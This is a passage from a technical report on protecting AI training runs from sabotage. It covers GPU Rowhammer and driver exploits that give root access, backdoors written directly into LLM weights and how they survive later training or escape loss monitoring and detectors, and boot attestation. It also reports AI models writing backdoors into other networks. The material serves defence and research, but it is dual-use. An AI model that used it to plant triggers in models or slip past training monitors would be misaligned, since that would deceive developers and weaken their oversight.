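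On the malicious chip, the simplest version of the attack worked on every image with the trigger. On normal hardware, fewer than 1% of those images led to the wrong answer. Two standard tools for finding backdoors, Neural Cleanse and MNTD, found nothing in the model. The experiments used image models and specialised chips for devices such as phones and cars, and did not cover training. They still show that checking weights alone can miss a backdoor, since the harmful part of this one was never in the weights.

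### Rowhammer on graphics cards

Unlike the attacks above, Rowhammer doesn't require a device with permission to write to memory. Memory chips store each bit as an electric charge in a cell, and the cells are arranged in rows. Opening one row many times in quick succession drains charge from the rows beside it, which can flip a 1 to a 0 or a 0 to a 1. An attacker can therefore change someone else's data while accessing only their own.

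Memory chips already have some protection. They restore every cell's charge many times a second and give extra refreshes to the neighbours of rows that seem to be under attack. Researchers have defeated these protections on ordinary computer memory for years. *GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) did so for the first time on a separate graphics card, an NVIDIA RTX A6000 with GDDR6 memory, and reported eight flipped bits across the four banks, or sections of memory, tested.

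Flipping a single bit in a model's weights reduced accuracy by between 56 and 80 percentage points in five image-recognition models. The weights were in a 16-bit format in which five bits, the exponent, set the size of the number. Flipping the highest of these bits turns a weight of 0.5 into 32,768. The attacker had to share the GPU with the victim, and the card's error correction had to be off. Such crude sabotage would probably be easy to notice in a training run.

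The more powerful attacks that followed in 2026 used similar bit flips to change the GPU's page tables, which record where each program's data is in memory and so keep programs apart. By changing one entry, an ordinary GPU program could gain access to all the card's memory and then to the server. In the table, ECC means error-correcting memory, and root is full control of the server's operating system.

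| Attack | Cards on which it flipped bits | Flips found | Most serious result | Protections switched on for that result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer | RTX A6000 | 8 in four banks | Accuracy down 56–80 points | Neither ECC nor IOMMU needed bypassing |
| GDDRHammer | 16 of 17 RTX A6000s | 129 per bank on average | Control of all the server's memory | None |
| GeForge | RTX 3060 and RTX A6000 | 1,171 and 202 | Control of the server's memory | None |
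| GPUBreach | RTX A6000 | 5.6 per bank | Root | IOMMU |
| GPUThor | RTX A4000, A4500, A5000 and A6000 | 4,548 to 23,597 per bank | Root | IOMMU and ECC |

*GDDRHammer*, by Hu, Brown and colleagues, showed that the first result applied to more than one card. They counted 129 flips per bank on their main test card, and the cards ranged from 233 to 4,051 flips per gigabyte. Once they had found a suitable flip, they needed 63 seconds on average to gain control of the server's memory. The figures for GeForge, which another team developed, come from Tom's Hardware. Both attacks worked only with the IOMMU off.

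*GPUBreach* (Lin, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that got past the IOMMU, which kept the GPU out of most of the server's memory. The GPU still had to exchange messages with its driver, the program that controls it from the server. The driver accepted values from the GPU without checking them, so the researchers gained root by putting false values in those messages. They found dozens of places in the driver with this weakness, and say that NVIDIA could fix them by making the driver treat everything from the GPU as untrusted.

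GPUBreach also describes a way to damage a model that is harder to detect. A single instruction was changed in the copy of cuBLAS, NVIDIA's library for matrix arithmetic, in the GPU's memory. Accuracy fell from as much as 80% to zero, although the weights stayed the same. In terms of a training step, the attack changed the function *f* but not its inputs. Hashes of the weights and of the library's file on disk would still have matched.

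### What error correction stopped

After GPUHammer, NVIDIA advised customers to turn on ECC, according to The Hacker News (2025). ECC stores check bits beside the data. On the A6000, one byte of check bits appears to protect each 16 bytes. ECC can correct one flipped bit in that group and detect two, but three flipped bits may give the same check result as a single flipped bit in a different place. ECC then flips a correct bit and raises no alarm.

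On these cards, ECC takes up 6.25% of the memory and can slow work by up to 10%, so some operators leave it off. GPUBreach reports two cloud providers that left it off by default. ECC would have stopped GPUHammer, GDDRHammer, GeForge and GPUBreach, because none of them produced enough flips for two or three to land in the same group.

In *GPUThor*, Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026) produced up to 23,500 times as many bit flips as GPUHammer. With ECC off, they found 387 groups of 16 bytes with two flips and two groups with three across four cards. They then turned ECC on in an A6000 and attacked four of its memory banks. This caused 94 errors that ECC detected but could not correct, about one an hour, and each forced a GPU reset. It also caused one triple flip that ECC wrongly treated as corrected.

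That one silent error was enough to gain root, even with the IOMMU on. An attacker could also use the detected errors, because GPU programs kept running for about ten milliseconds before the system stopped them. With the IOMMU off, a common default on Ubuntu, that was long enough to gain root.

ECC still made the attack much harder. On the same A6000, finding a usable bit flip and gaining root took about a minute with ECC off, while the search alone took around four days with it on. With ECC on, the attack also leaves evidence, because the card counts the errors it corrects and an administrator can watch for a sudden rise. Lin and colleagues warn that the counter becomes unreliable after a few thousand errors. NVIDIA published new guidance in August 2026, according to CyberInsider.

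### Does any of this reach training accelerators?

The cards in which Rowhammer has flipped bits all use GDDR6 memory and are mostly found in workstations and smaller cloud servers. Large training runs use accelerators such as the A100, H100 and B200, which have high-bandwidth memory (HBM), made of stacked memory chips. Nobody has published a Rowhammer attack that flips bits in a GPU's HBM. GPUHammer reported no flips on an A100. GPUThor, the strongest attack so far, caused none on an A30, which has HBM2, or on the newer GDDR6 cards in its tests.

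The researchers tested only two HBM cards, using attacks designed around the defences in GDDR6. Olgun and Osseiran (2023), however, flipped bits in six HBM2 chips in *Read Disturbance in High Bandwidth Memory*, using laboratory boards that gave them closer control of the memory than a GPU program has. They also found that a modern chip had an undocumented defence that tracks how often each row is opened, which may help explain why the attacks failed on real GPUs. ITdaily's *Nvidia GPUs Vulnerable to Bitflip Attack; Enabling ECC Helps* lists the A100, H100 and B200 among the cards for which NVIDIA recommends ECC.

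Newer HBM also has error correction inside the memory chips. This makes single bit flips less useful to an attacker, but it may not stop several at once. The GPUThor and GDDRHammer papers both cite Phoenix, a 2026 attack that succeeded against DDR5 with built-in error correction. Many current servers use DDR5 as the main memory for their CPUs, so an attacker might get into a training server that way even if attacks on the HBM fail.

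Rowhammer also requires the attacker to run a program on the target machine. A large training job normally has its GPUs to itself, so a stranger can't run code beside it. But an employee, or an intruder with an employee's account, could run an ordinary job on the same server a week earlier, gain root and install something in the BMC. An attacker who can already reach the management network would find a weak BMC password a much easier way in than four days of hammering.

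## Does a change made during training last, and would anyone notice?

An attacker who can write to a server's memory or to the checkpoint store still has two problems. Training keeps changing the weights until the run ends, so it may undo the attacker's change. The developer may also notice the change, because they monitor the run, mainly through the loss, the measure of error that training tries to lower. For a language model, the loss at each step in the text is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token.

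### What the loss curve reveals

Banerjee and Aarne argue that crude changes to the weights are easy to notice, partly because of records that developers already keep. Developers routinely save checkpoints along with the loss on a validation set, which is text the model never trains on, so a jump in loss caused by random noise would stand out. Anyone can detect pruning, which sets weights to zero, by counting the zeros. A checkpoint swap needn't cause a jump in loss or add zeros, so Banerjee and Aarne recommend signed checksums to guard against it.

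Their argument works for damage that affects the whole model, but it doesn't cover a small edit to the genuine weights that changes one rare behaviour and leaves the rest almost unchanged.

If such an edit raises the loss by 5 on one token in ten million, the probability the model gives the correct answer on that token falls to about 1/150 of what it was. The average loss rises by only 0.0000005.

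Ordinary variation in loss between steps is far larger than the edit's effect. Early in the Solar Open run, each batch held roughly 54 million tokens. If the loss on single tokens typically varies by about 2.5 around its average, chance differences between batches of that size would move the average loss by about 0.0003, nearly 700 times as much as the edit would. The real variation is greater, because tokens from the same document tend to be similarly easy or hard to predict.

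Using a fixed validation set removes the variation in loss caused by different batches, but the loss still changes as training continues, and the set may not contain the affected token. It also may not contain a backdoor's trigger, and then only the edit's side effects can change the loss.

### Backdoors written directly into the weights

Three papers from September and November 2026 show how small such an edit can be. *BadEngram* (Fogel, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack on a component that some new models use as a built-in memory. The model looks up short sequences of words in a large table of learned values and mixes the results into its calculations. The researchers left the table unchanged and spent a few hours on one GPU retraining only the weights that do the mixing. The retrained model often complied with harmful requests that contained a meaningless string.

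*Lazare, veni foras* (Zeng, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack called Lazarus that changes fewer than ten neurons, each with thousands of weights. The researchers rewrote dormant neurons, which barely affect the model's predictions on normal text, so that a trigger made the model produce a chosen command. An AI coding agent, Claude Code, found the central idea by itself in February 2026. The researchers include an insider with write access to the weights among the possible attackers.

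*Can LLMs Write Backdoors?* (Wang, Lu and Li, 2026) tested whether five AI models could edit the weights of other networks. The models could inspect the weights but had no training examples and could not run the network they were changing. GPT-6 Astra succeeded on all three target networks. The other four each succeeded on one or both of the image networks but not on the third.

| Attack | Target | Change | Success with the trigger | Behaviour without it |
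|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadEngram | Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, 176 billion weights | 32.8 million weights (0.019%) | 47.8% and 64.0% on two sets of harmful requests | Complied with 0.9% and 0%; 84 of 100 factual questions right, against 87 before |
| Lazarus | Nemotron-Terminal-8B | 7 neurons | At least 98.8% | Command never appeared in the tests |
| Lazarus | Qwen3.6-27B | 6 neurons | 83.7% | Completed 37 of 88 terminal tasks, against 41 before |
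| Edit by GPT-6 Astra | Small digit-recognition network | 6 weights | 100% | Accuracy unchanged at 94.99% |
| Edit by GPT-6 Astra | Qwen2.5-0.5B, sorting news articles | 119,300 weights (0.02%) | 100% | Accuracy 94.50%, against 94.79% before |

The Lazarus success rates measure how often the model predicted the command in recorded sessions, so they may not match what an agent would do when working freely. Changing fewer weights also doesn't always make a backdoor harder to notice. On an image-recognition network, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash changed 29,769 weights and GPT-6 Astra changed 83,407. Both backdoors worked every time, but accuracy fell from 92% to 69% after the smaller edit and to 91% after the larger one.

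All three teams demonstrated their attacks on finished models. Fogel and colleagues call their backdoor persistent, but in their tests this means that it survives saving and reloading. The results therefore apply most directly to an attacker who reaches the final checkpoint before deployment. An attacker who edits the weights halfway through a run also needs the change to survive the remaining training steps.

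### When later training erases a change

How long a change lasts depends first on which part of the training step the attacker altered. Altered training code affects every step until someone removes it, whereas an alteration to the optimizer state fades by itself. With β₁ at 0.9, a common setting, less than 0.003% of an alteration to the average *m* remains after 100 steps. But by then the alteration has moved the weights, and nothing automatically moves them back.

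For a backdoor in the weights, the outcome depends on how ordinary training pushes against it. Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, analyse this with an approximation for a single step. In simplified form:

*L*(*w* − η*g*) ≈ *L*(*w*) − η(*g* · *b*)

Here *L* is the loss on the backdoor behaviour, which is low when the backdoor works well. The gradient *g* comes from ordinary training data, and *b* is the gradient of *L*. If *g* and *b* point in similar directions, their product is positive, so ordinary training lowers *L* and strengthens the backdoor. If they point in opposite directions, the backdoor weakens. If they are unrelated, the product is close to zero and the backdoor stays roughly as it was. A backdoor that starts strong can also weaken more before it stops working.

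The best-known early evidence that backdoors can last is *Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic. They trained models to write insecure code in response to a trigger, and the behaviour survived later safety training. According to Zhan and colleagues' account of the study, the behaviour became slightly more frequent in one configuration.

Later experiments show that whether a backdoor survives further training depends heavily on how the attacker made it. Cui, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, put backdoors into three small models and then trained the models on clean examples of the same task, judging whether film reviews were positive or negative. The table gives the share of triggered inputs on which each backdoor worked, before and after that training.

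| Method | Qwen2.5-0.5B | Qwen2.5-1.5B | LLaMA3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned examples with a plain trigger | 100% → 70% | 46% → 0% | 87% → 4% |
| BadEdit, a direct edit to the weights | 69% → 48% | 53% → 54% | 49% → 53% |
| P-Trojan, with a trigger chosen to survive training | 100% → 100% | 100% → 100% | 100% → 100% |

BadEdit is the closest of these to tampering with a checkpoint. Its success rate held steady in the two larger models, but that is weaker evidence than it seems because the task has only two answers. If the attacker's target was one of them, as in BadEdit's original design, a model without any backdoor might also score about 50%.

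P-Trojan's trigger makes the backdoor's gradients resemble those of the clean task. Their similarity was 0.60, on a scale where 1 means the same direction, compared with 0.20 for the plain trigger. The plain trigger's backdoor faded, although the single-step formula would predict that any positive similarity strengthens a backdoor. The formula describes only one step, and gradients change as training continues. Cui and colleagues measured similarity at the output of the model's last layer, which is only a proxy for similarity across all the weights.

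The researchers then trained the models on programming and mathematics, and the P-Trojan backdoor still worked on at least 99% of triggered inputs. That training included some film reviews to stop the models forgetting the old task. When the researchers left the reviews out for one model, the backdoor's success rate fell to 67%. Techniques that help a model keep its old skills may therefore help it keep a backdoor too.

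Zhan and colleagues tested larger models that work as programming agents. Their backdoor made the agent send a file of passwords to the attacker when a certain comment appeared in the code. After 3,000 updates on clean examples, the backdoor's success rate fell from 100% to 20% in a model with 7 billion weights and to 7% in one with 30 billion. Reinforcement learning, in which the model practises tasks and receives rewards, then left the rates at 20% and 8%. Each figure comes from 100 test cases, so the rise from 7% to 8% means little. When the attacker prepared the backdoor to survive later training, its success rate after both stages was 76% in the smaller model and 36% in the larger one.

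A backdoor can also be planted much earlier, during pretraining, the long first phase of training. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026), researchers trained models with 0.6 to 4 billion weights from scratch on poisoned text. The backdoors survived a full sequence of clean fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning. The researchers changed the data, not the training system, but their result shows that what a model learns in pretraining can persist through all the later phases.

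These experiments don't show how long a Lazarus-style edit would last in the middle of pretraining. Normal text barely activates the edited neurons, so their gradients are very small, which suggests that training would barely change them. But Adam divides each weight's update by √*v*, a measure of its recent gradient size, so small gradients can still move a weight at normal speed if they keep the same sign. Many runs also use weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step. With a learning rate of 0.0003 and a decay setting of 0.1, a weight that nothing else moved would keep about 74% of its size after 10,000 steps and 5% after 100,000. An attacker who can choose when to act would probably do better near the end of the run.

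### Silent data corruption as cover

Faulty hardware can also change weights accidentally. Meta attributed six interruptions in 54 days of training Llama 3 to silent data corruption, and Google estimated that it encountered one case every week or two while training Gemini. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (Ma, Pei and colleagues, 2025) cites both figures, which date from 2024. More recent cases that Salpekar and colleagues investigated at Meta suggest the problem has continued on larger clusters.

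Ma and colleagues studied 15 servers that had failed a cloud provider's tests. They paired each with a healthy server and trained identical models on both, using software that made the calculations exactly repeatable. The healthy servers always produced identical results, so any difference came from the faulty one.

Errors often came in bursts, and three of the faulty servers made none in the first experiment. When the researchers reset the weights to the correct values after every step, the error in the gradient never exceeded about 5% of the gradient's size. When they let the errors build up, the loss stayed close to the healthy servers' loss while the weights drifted away from the correct ones. A normal loss curve is therefore poor evidence that the weights are right, even when nobody is trying to hide anything. In separate fine-tuning tests, some servers caused spikes in the loss, which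 in some cases ruined the model.

Cloud providers check for faulty servers with stress tests and a short training run whose results must match stored values. They repeat the tests when a customer returns a machine, but a large job may keep its machines for months. Some of the 15 servers passed the tests at first and became faulty only after use.

Developers can also check for errors during the run. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao, 2026) describes a method that repeats the latest training step when it detects signs of an error, such as invalid numbers or brief jumps in the loss or the gradient. This limited the damage in models with up to 1.3 billion weights. *TrainSDC* (Xia, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports that errors had lasting effects when they hit the calculation that decides which earlier tokens the model attends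 to. The system it describes repeats that calculation and monitors other calculations, which slowed training by 1.65% to 6.76%.

An attacker can benefit when sabotage looks like a hardware fault. The alleged sabotage at ByteDance was intermittent, and so were the hardware faults in some of the servers that Ma and colleagues studied. If the cause is an attack, the usual remedy of replacing the server and reloading the last checkpoint may remove the altered machine before anyone examines it and leave altered shared code or an altered checkpoint in use.

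Engineers can often tell a hardware fault from tampering by checking where the problem reappears. A hardware fault stays with one machine, while altered shared code causes errors wherever it runs, and an altered checkpoint gives the same wrong results on healthy machines. Code altered on a single machine looks like a hardware fault. Reinstalling the software from a trusted copy usually exposes the change because the errors stop, but altered firmware can survive the reinstallation.

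Subversion is harder to mistake for an accident once it is found, because a random fault is very unlikely to produce a working backdoor. But it is also harder to find, because monitoring for hardware errors checks for large disturbances, and a careful edit may cause none.

### What behavioural tests and weight inspection add

Behavioural tests tend to reveal sabotage but are much weaker against the edits described above. Chance could easily explain completing 37 of 88 tasks instead of 41, or answering 84 questions correctly instead of 87. Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* quotes a warning from Microsoft and NVIDIA: "No volume of behavioral testing establishes what an artifact is, only how it behaves."

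Guessing the trigger is hard because there are so many possibilities. The main BadEngram trigger consists of three capital letters, a hyphen and four digits, a pattern that allows about 176 million strings. Trying them all at ten a second would take more than six months, and a tester wouldn't know the pattern. A partial match may sometimes be enough. In a small test model, the first five tokens of a six-token trigger worked about 80% of the time, but the first four worked only 12%.

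Another approach is to monitor the model's internal activity while it runs. Cui and colleagues tried such a detector on P-Trojan. It caught 99% of triggered inputs but also flagged 10% of normal ones, which would be far too many to block in a busy service.

A defender can inspect a model's weights without knowing the trigger. Zeng and colleagues built a detector that looks for neurons with unusual weights and needs no clean copy of the model to compare against. It caught 32 of 35 edited checkpoints and wrongly flagged 3 of 31 clean ones. At these error rates, if one checkpoint in a thousand had been edited, only about 1% of flagged checkpoints would be edited ones. The researchers trained and tested the detector on variants of their own attack, so it may do worse against other kinds of edit.

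Two AI models attempted the same task, with up to two hours for each checkpoint. GPT-6 Astra identified 73% of the edited checkpoints but gave no verdict on almost all the clean ones. Claude Opus 5.5 cleared 93% of the clean checkpoints but also 41% of the edited ones.

A model's developer has an advantage over an outside inspector because it can compare each checkpoint with earlier ones from the same run. Zeng and colleagues note that ordinary fine-tuning spreads changes across the weights, while their backdoor makes large changes to a few groups of them. With common settings, the Adam optimizer also rarely moves a weight by much more than the learning rate in one step. At a learning rate of 0.0003, a weight that moved by more than about 0.03 between checkpoints 100 steps apart would need an explanation. This check would miss an attacker who spread the change over many steps or altered the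 training code to produce it gradually. It also needs an earlier checkpoint that the attacker hasn't changed.

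## How does a server prove which software it booted?

Unlike the weights, the software that computes them can be checked against known-good hashes. But a compromised operating system, when asked for its hash, can return the hash of the genuine version. In measured boot, each piece of software hashes the next one and records the result before starting it, so an altered piece can't hide its own hash.

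### From power-on to the training container

When a server powers on, its main processor first runs a small, fixed piece of code that measures the firmware. This code is a root of trust, a component that every later check assumes is working correctly. The Trusted Computing Group, an industry body, says in its *Trusted Platform Module Library* standard (2019) that roots of trust "must be trusted because misbehavior is not detectable". Ruiloba Portilla (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability Standards in the Age of AI*, notes that a root built into hardware is harder to tamper with than one in firmware, but also harder to patch. Designers therefore try to keep hardware roots small and simple.

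From there, each stage measures the next.

| Stage | What hashes it | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| UEFI firmware | Root of trust | Prepares the hardware |
| Bootloader | UEFI firmware | Finds and loads the operating system |
| Kernel | Bootloader | Controls memory, devices and programs |
| Drivers, libraries and programs | Kernel | Run the GPUs and start containers |
| Training container | Software that starts containers | Holds PyTorch and the training code |

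If the chain of measurements stops at the kernel, it leaves out the training code. Linux's Integrity Measurement Architecture (IMA) continues the chain by hashing programs, libraries and drivers as the kernel loads them. The software that starts containers can also record the digest of each container image.

IMA works best for compiled programs and may miss scripts that load while a program runs, according to *A Framework for Continuous Remote Attestation in Confidential Computing Environments* (Spina, Warner and colleagues, 2026), a draft from the US non-profit research organisation MITRE. This matters for AI because most training code is written in Python, which a separate program, the interpreter, reads and executes. IMA may therefore record the genuine interpreter and miss an altered script. An image digest would also miss an edit made after the container started. To close these gaps,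 an operator can set IMA to hash the Python files too, or make the container's files read-only.

### Refusing code and recording it

Secure boot uses the same chain of stages to block unapproved software. The manufacturer signs approved software with a private key and stores the matching public key in the device. Each stage checks the signature on the next and starts it only if the signature is valid. Measured boot alone does not block any software. TCG allows a machine to enter any state, including an insecure one, as long as it reports the state accurately.

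Ruiloba Portilla explains that secure boot needs no secret on the device, because it only has to stop anyone overwriting the public key. To send a signed report, the device must also hold a private key, and anyone who extracts that key can forge reports.

A training cluster benefits from using both secure boot and measured boot. Secure boot works immediately and without a network, but it accepts any software with a valid signature, including an old version with a known flaw. Measured boot records exactly which version ran, but it protects the cluster only if another machine reads the record and acts on it.

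### The extend rule

The record needs a place where later software can't rewrite it. On most servers this is the Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a separate chip or a protected part of the processor with its own memory. A server's TPM normally has 24 registers for measurements, each the size of one hash. Osborn and Challener (2013) describe the rule that protects them. Software can't set a register directly. It can only send the TPM a measurement, and the TPM then "extends" the register:

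*new register = H(old register followed by measurement)*

Suppose a server records three stages in one register, which starts at *R*₀, a string of zeros. Let *m*₁, *m*₂ and *m*₃ be the hashes of the genuine firmware, bootloader and kernel. A normal start gives:

- *R*₁ = H(*R*₀, *m*₁)
- *R*₂ = H(*R*₁, *m*₂)
- *R*₃ = H(*R*₂, *m*₃)

Now suppose an attacker has altered the bootloader, so that its hash is *x* instead of *m*₂. The genuine firmware records *x* before the bootloader runs:

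- *R*₁ = H(*R*₀, *m*₁)
- *S*₂ = H(*R*₁, *x*)
- *S*₃ = H(*S*₂, *m*₃)

The final value *S*₃ differs from *R*₃, even though the firmware and the kernel are genuine. Once the altered bootloader is running, it can load a malicious kernel and record the genuine hash *m*₃ for it, but the register will still end at *S*₃. To reach *R*₃, the bootloader would have to find a measurement *y* for which H(*S*₂, *y*) equals *R*₃, which is infeasible if the hash function is sound. Restarting the server resets the register to zeros, but the firmware then measures the altered bootloader again.

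The order matters as well, because recording *m*₂ before *m*₁ would give a different result. One register can therefore summarise any number of measurements in sequence. The server also keeps an event log that lists each measurement that went into the register.

The rule works only if every stage before the first altered one sends the TPM correct measurements. An attacker who controls the root of trust can send *m*₁, *m*₂ and *m*₃ to the TPM in the right order, whatever the server runs, and the register will still end at *R*₃.

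### Remote attestation, step by step

A correct register is of little use if only the server can read it. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, 2023) defines the standard roles for sending the record elsewhere. The attester is the machine being checked, the verifier checks its evidence, and the relying party uses the result to make a decision. In a training cluster, the attester would be a server, the verifier a service run by the security team, and the relying party the orchestrator or the store of encryption keys.

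An exchange with a TPM takes six steps:

1. The verifier sends a nonce, an unpredictable number that it uses only once. This stops an attacker from replaying a report that the server signed before the tampering.
2. The TPM signs the register values together with the nonce. It uses an attestation key that can't sign outside data disguised as a TPM report, so malware on the server can't get a false report signed.
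3. The server adds its event log. The log has no signature, but the verifier can repeat the extend calculation from its entries and compare the result with the signed registers. A changed or missing entry gives a different result.
4. The verifier checks the certificates behind the attestation key. The TPM's manufacturer vouches for a key in the chip, and a certificate authority uses that key to confirm that the attestation key belongs to a genuine TPM. A certificate from the server's manufacturer can confirm which machine contains the chip.
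5. The verifier compares the log entries with reference values, the known-good hashes.
6. The verifier applies its policy and sends a signed result to the relying party, which decides what the server may do.

An intruder who controls one server could pass all six steps by forwarding the verifier's challenge to a clean server and returning that server's answer. To prevent this, Spina and colleagues require the signed report to include a hash of the public key that protects the network connection. The clean server's report then contains a hash of its own key, so the intruder can't use the report for their own connection.

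The verifier also has to know which machines belong to the cluster. Birkholz and colleagues give the example of a company that wants to admit only the healthy laptops it owns, not every healthy laptop from the same manufacturer. A training cluster similarly needs a list of its own servers' keys. Otherwise, a correctly configured server that belongs to someone else could pass attestation.

### Keeping an unverified server out of the job

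The simplest way to enforce the result is to encrypt something the job needs and give the key only to servers that pass. *Hardware-Enabled Security* (Bartock, Souppaya and Knoll, 2026), a NIST draft, demonstrates this with a finished model. The program that will run the model creates a pair of keys and puts the public one in its attestation request. An attestation service checks the evidence and returns a signed token. The program sends the token to a key broker, which compares the token's contents with reference values. If they match, the broker asks a separate key management system for the model's key, and that system applies its own policy. The broker then encrypts the key so that only the requesting program can read it.

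The same sequence could protect the keys to a run's training data and checkpoints. If different people controlled the two policies, it would be harder for one insider to approve an altered server. An attacker who took over the orchestrator could send the job to an unverified server, but that server couldn't decrypt the checkpoint.

A server that has been denied keys can still send false gradients to the others, so the cluster also has to control which machines can join the job's network. Spina and colleagues suggest giving each machine a short-lived credential that it can renew only while it keeps passing attestation checks. Servers would accept connections only from machines with a valid credential. The credential should last no more than two or three times the interval between checks, so that a machine that fails soon loses access.

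Servers have to pass these checks whenever they join the job, not only at the start of the run. On the largest clusters, servers can fail and be replaced many times a day. Each replacement should pass these checks before it receives any weights or contributes a gradient.

A strict rule can also stop a legitimate training run. The Solar Open cluster had only three spare servers. If an error in the reference values had made four healthy servers fail the check, the job could not have started. An operator will be tempted to switch the check off when that happens, so the cluster needs an agreed way to correct reference values quickly, with a second person's approval.

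### GPUs, network cards and management controllers

The TPM records what the main processor loads, but GPUs, DPUs and BMCs start their own firmware, and a BMC may have been running for months before the server's latest restart. Birkholz and colleagues call a machine like this a composite device. The verifier can trust it only after examining evidence from each part.

Many of these components have no TPM. A common alternative is the Device Identifier Composition Engine (DICE), another Trusted Computing Group standard. The manufacturer gives each chip a random secret that only its first, unchangeable code can read. At start-up, that code calculates a new secret:

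*next secret = F(device secret, H(firmware))*

F is a one-way function, so nobody can work out the device secret from the new secret. The code blocks further access to the device secret and passes the new secret to the first firmware, which derives its signing key from it. If an attacker alters that firmware, F produces a different secret, and so a different key, which the manufacturer's certificate does not cover. Each later stage receives its own secret in the same way, with a certificate that lists its hash.

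The Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM), from the standards body DMTF, defines the messages that carry this evidence. One component sends another a nonce and receives its certificates and a signed list of measurements. The exchange is the same as in remote attestation, but it can take place inside one server. NVIDIA has used SPDM in its data-centre GPUs since the H100 and publishes signed manifests of reference values for their firmware and drivers.

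Spina and colleagues want a separate report from every GPU, and the whole server fails attestation if any one of them fails. Each GPU's nonce has to come from the same inputs as the main processor's, so that an attacker can't combine a good processor report from one server with a good GPU report from another. The report should also confirm minimum firmware and driver versions, because an intruder could otherwise reinstall an old version with a valid signature and a known flaw.

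Operators often send GPU evidence to the manufacturer's online service, which returns a signed verdict. They then depend on a manufacturer such as NVIDIA to run that service honestly and keep it available, as well as to make sound chips. Spina and colleagues don't treat this as inherently worse than checking the certificates directly, but they require each report to disclose which method the operator used. Operators of large clusters may prefer to check the certificates themselves so that a fault in an outside service can't stop their jobs.

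The BMC is a harder case because it can replace other firmware. Its own report isn't enough if malicious code controls the part that writes it. Some servers therefore have a separate security chip, or a protected block inside the BMC chip, that checks the BMC's firmware before it starts.

None of these methods shows whether someone replaced a part before delivery. *Validating the Integrity of Computing Devices* (Diamond, Grayson and colleagues, 2022), another NIST draft, describes a way to check this with equipment from Dell, HPE, Intel and others. The manufacturer stores verifiable information about the components inside each device, and the buyer compares it with the actual components on delivery and again during use. The comparison can reveal a swapped network card, but not a flaw that the manufacturer built into every card.

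### Keeping reference values current

A verifier needs a reference value for everything it checks, and these values come from many organisations. *Concise Reference Integrity Manifest* (Birkholz, Fossati and colleagues, 2024) proposes a common format in which manufacturers, distributors or device owners can supply them. Manufacturers can provide values for their own firmware, but only the cluster's operators can provide them for its training code and its particular combination of libraries. The Solar Open operators, who used a development build of PyTorch, would have had to calculate many of the reference hashes themselves.

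The best time to record the reference hashes is when the software is built, before it reaches a server. Recording them from a running server is quicker, but if an attacker has already altered that server, the altered hashes become the reference values and every server with the same change will pass.

The verifier's list of accepted values needs continual maintenance as components are updated. If the operators of a 100,000-GPU cluster update the firmware on 500 of its 12,500 servers a day, the update takes 25 days, and the verifier has to accept both the old and the new version throughout. If ten components are being updated this way, a server could have any of 1,024 valid combinations. Listing every possible final register value would be impractical, so the verifier checks the event log entry by entry. After the update, someone has to remove the old values, or an attacker could reinstall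 the old firmware and still pass the check.

TCG says a server can reduce this work by recording who signed a piece of software instead of its exact hash. The reference value then stays the same when the manufacturer releases an update, but the verifier can no longer tell a safe version from a flawed one from the same signer. TCG therefore suggests recording both when operators may need to block particular versions. For a training cluster, it would make sense to accept some components by signer but require exact hashes for the kernel, the GPU driver and the training container.

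An insider who can add a hash to the list of reference values can approve altered software without tampering with any server's measurements. Spina and colleagues divide the list in two. The platform vendor signs the values for the kernel, the operating system and the monitoring software, and the customer's administrators can't override them. The customer sets the values for its own containers. Spina and colleagues also recommend hashing the verifier's policy, because someone who changed it could make the verifier pass anything.

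This division helps against a researcher who wants to install a modified kernel. It helps less against a researcher who has permission to approve training containers, because they could approve a modified container and so give it a valid reference value. The verifier should therefore accept only hashes of containers that a second person has approved.

### When a correct report gives false assurance

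A new report can contain old measurements. Birkholz and colleagues point out that a nonce shows that the device signed the report after receiving the challenge, but the device may have taken the measurements earlier. If a server starts on 1 March and an intruder takes it over on 10 March, the TPM can sign a new report on 1 April that still describes the clean start. Boot measurements can therefore be weeks old by the end of a long training run. The Rowhammer attacks that gained control of a server also happened after start-up, so they would have left its boot measurements unchanged.

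Genuine software can also contain flaws. GPUBreach gained root through weaknesses in NVIDIA's own driver, which would have matched its reference value. In June 2025 the firmware security company Binarly reported that a utility signed under a Microsoft certificate, which most computers accept, had a flaw that let an attacker with administrator rights turn off secure boot. Microsoft then blocked 14 versions of the utility by their hashes. Measured boot would have helped, because the firmware records such a utility before running it. A training server has no reason to load one, so a verifier with a strict list of allowed software would have rejected the server.

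Measured boot protects less against the flaw that OffSeq described, which left memory unprotected early in start-up. A malicious device could change code in memory after the firmware had hashed it. The register would then hold the expected value even though the server ran the altered code.

Other bypasses affect the components that do the checking. In September 2025 Binarly described two flaws in Supermicro BMCs that let an attacker with administrator access install malicious firmware despite the signature check. One of them also bypassed the BMC's root of trust. In 2026 Lyakhov and Michael demonstrated a secure boot bypass on NVIDIA's BlueField-3, which raises the same concern for DPUs. If altered code runs early enough to control the later measurements, it can report the values that unaltered software would produce. A fault in unchangeable code is the worst case because the only complete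 repair may be to replace the chip.

The extend rule also depends on the TPM and the main processor restarting together. Someone who could reset the TPM alone, while the server kept running, could set the registers to zeros and enter the correct measurements in order. This attack is mainly a risk from people who have physical access to a separate TPM chip or control the hardware around it. Building the TPM into the processor makes the attack harder.

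Measured boot is still useful despite these cases, but the number of flaws an attacker needs depends on which stage they can reach. An intruder with ordinary administrator rights can't change the kernel on disk and restart the server without causing a measurement mismatch. To avoid one, they must either exploit a flaw in an earlier stage or attack again after each restart.

### Checking again while the job runs

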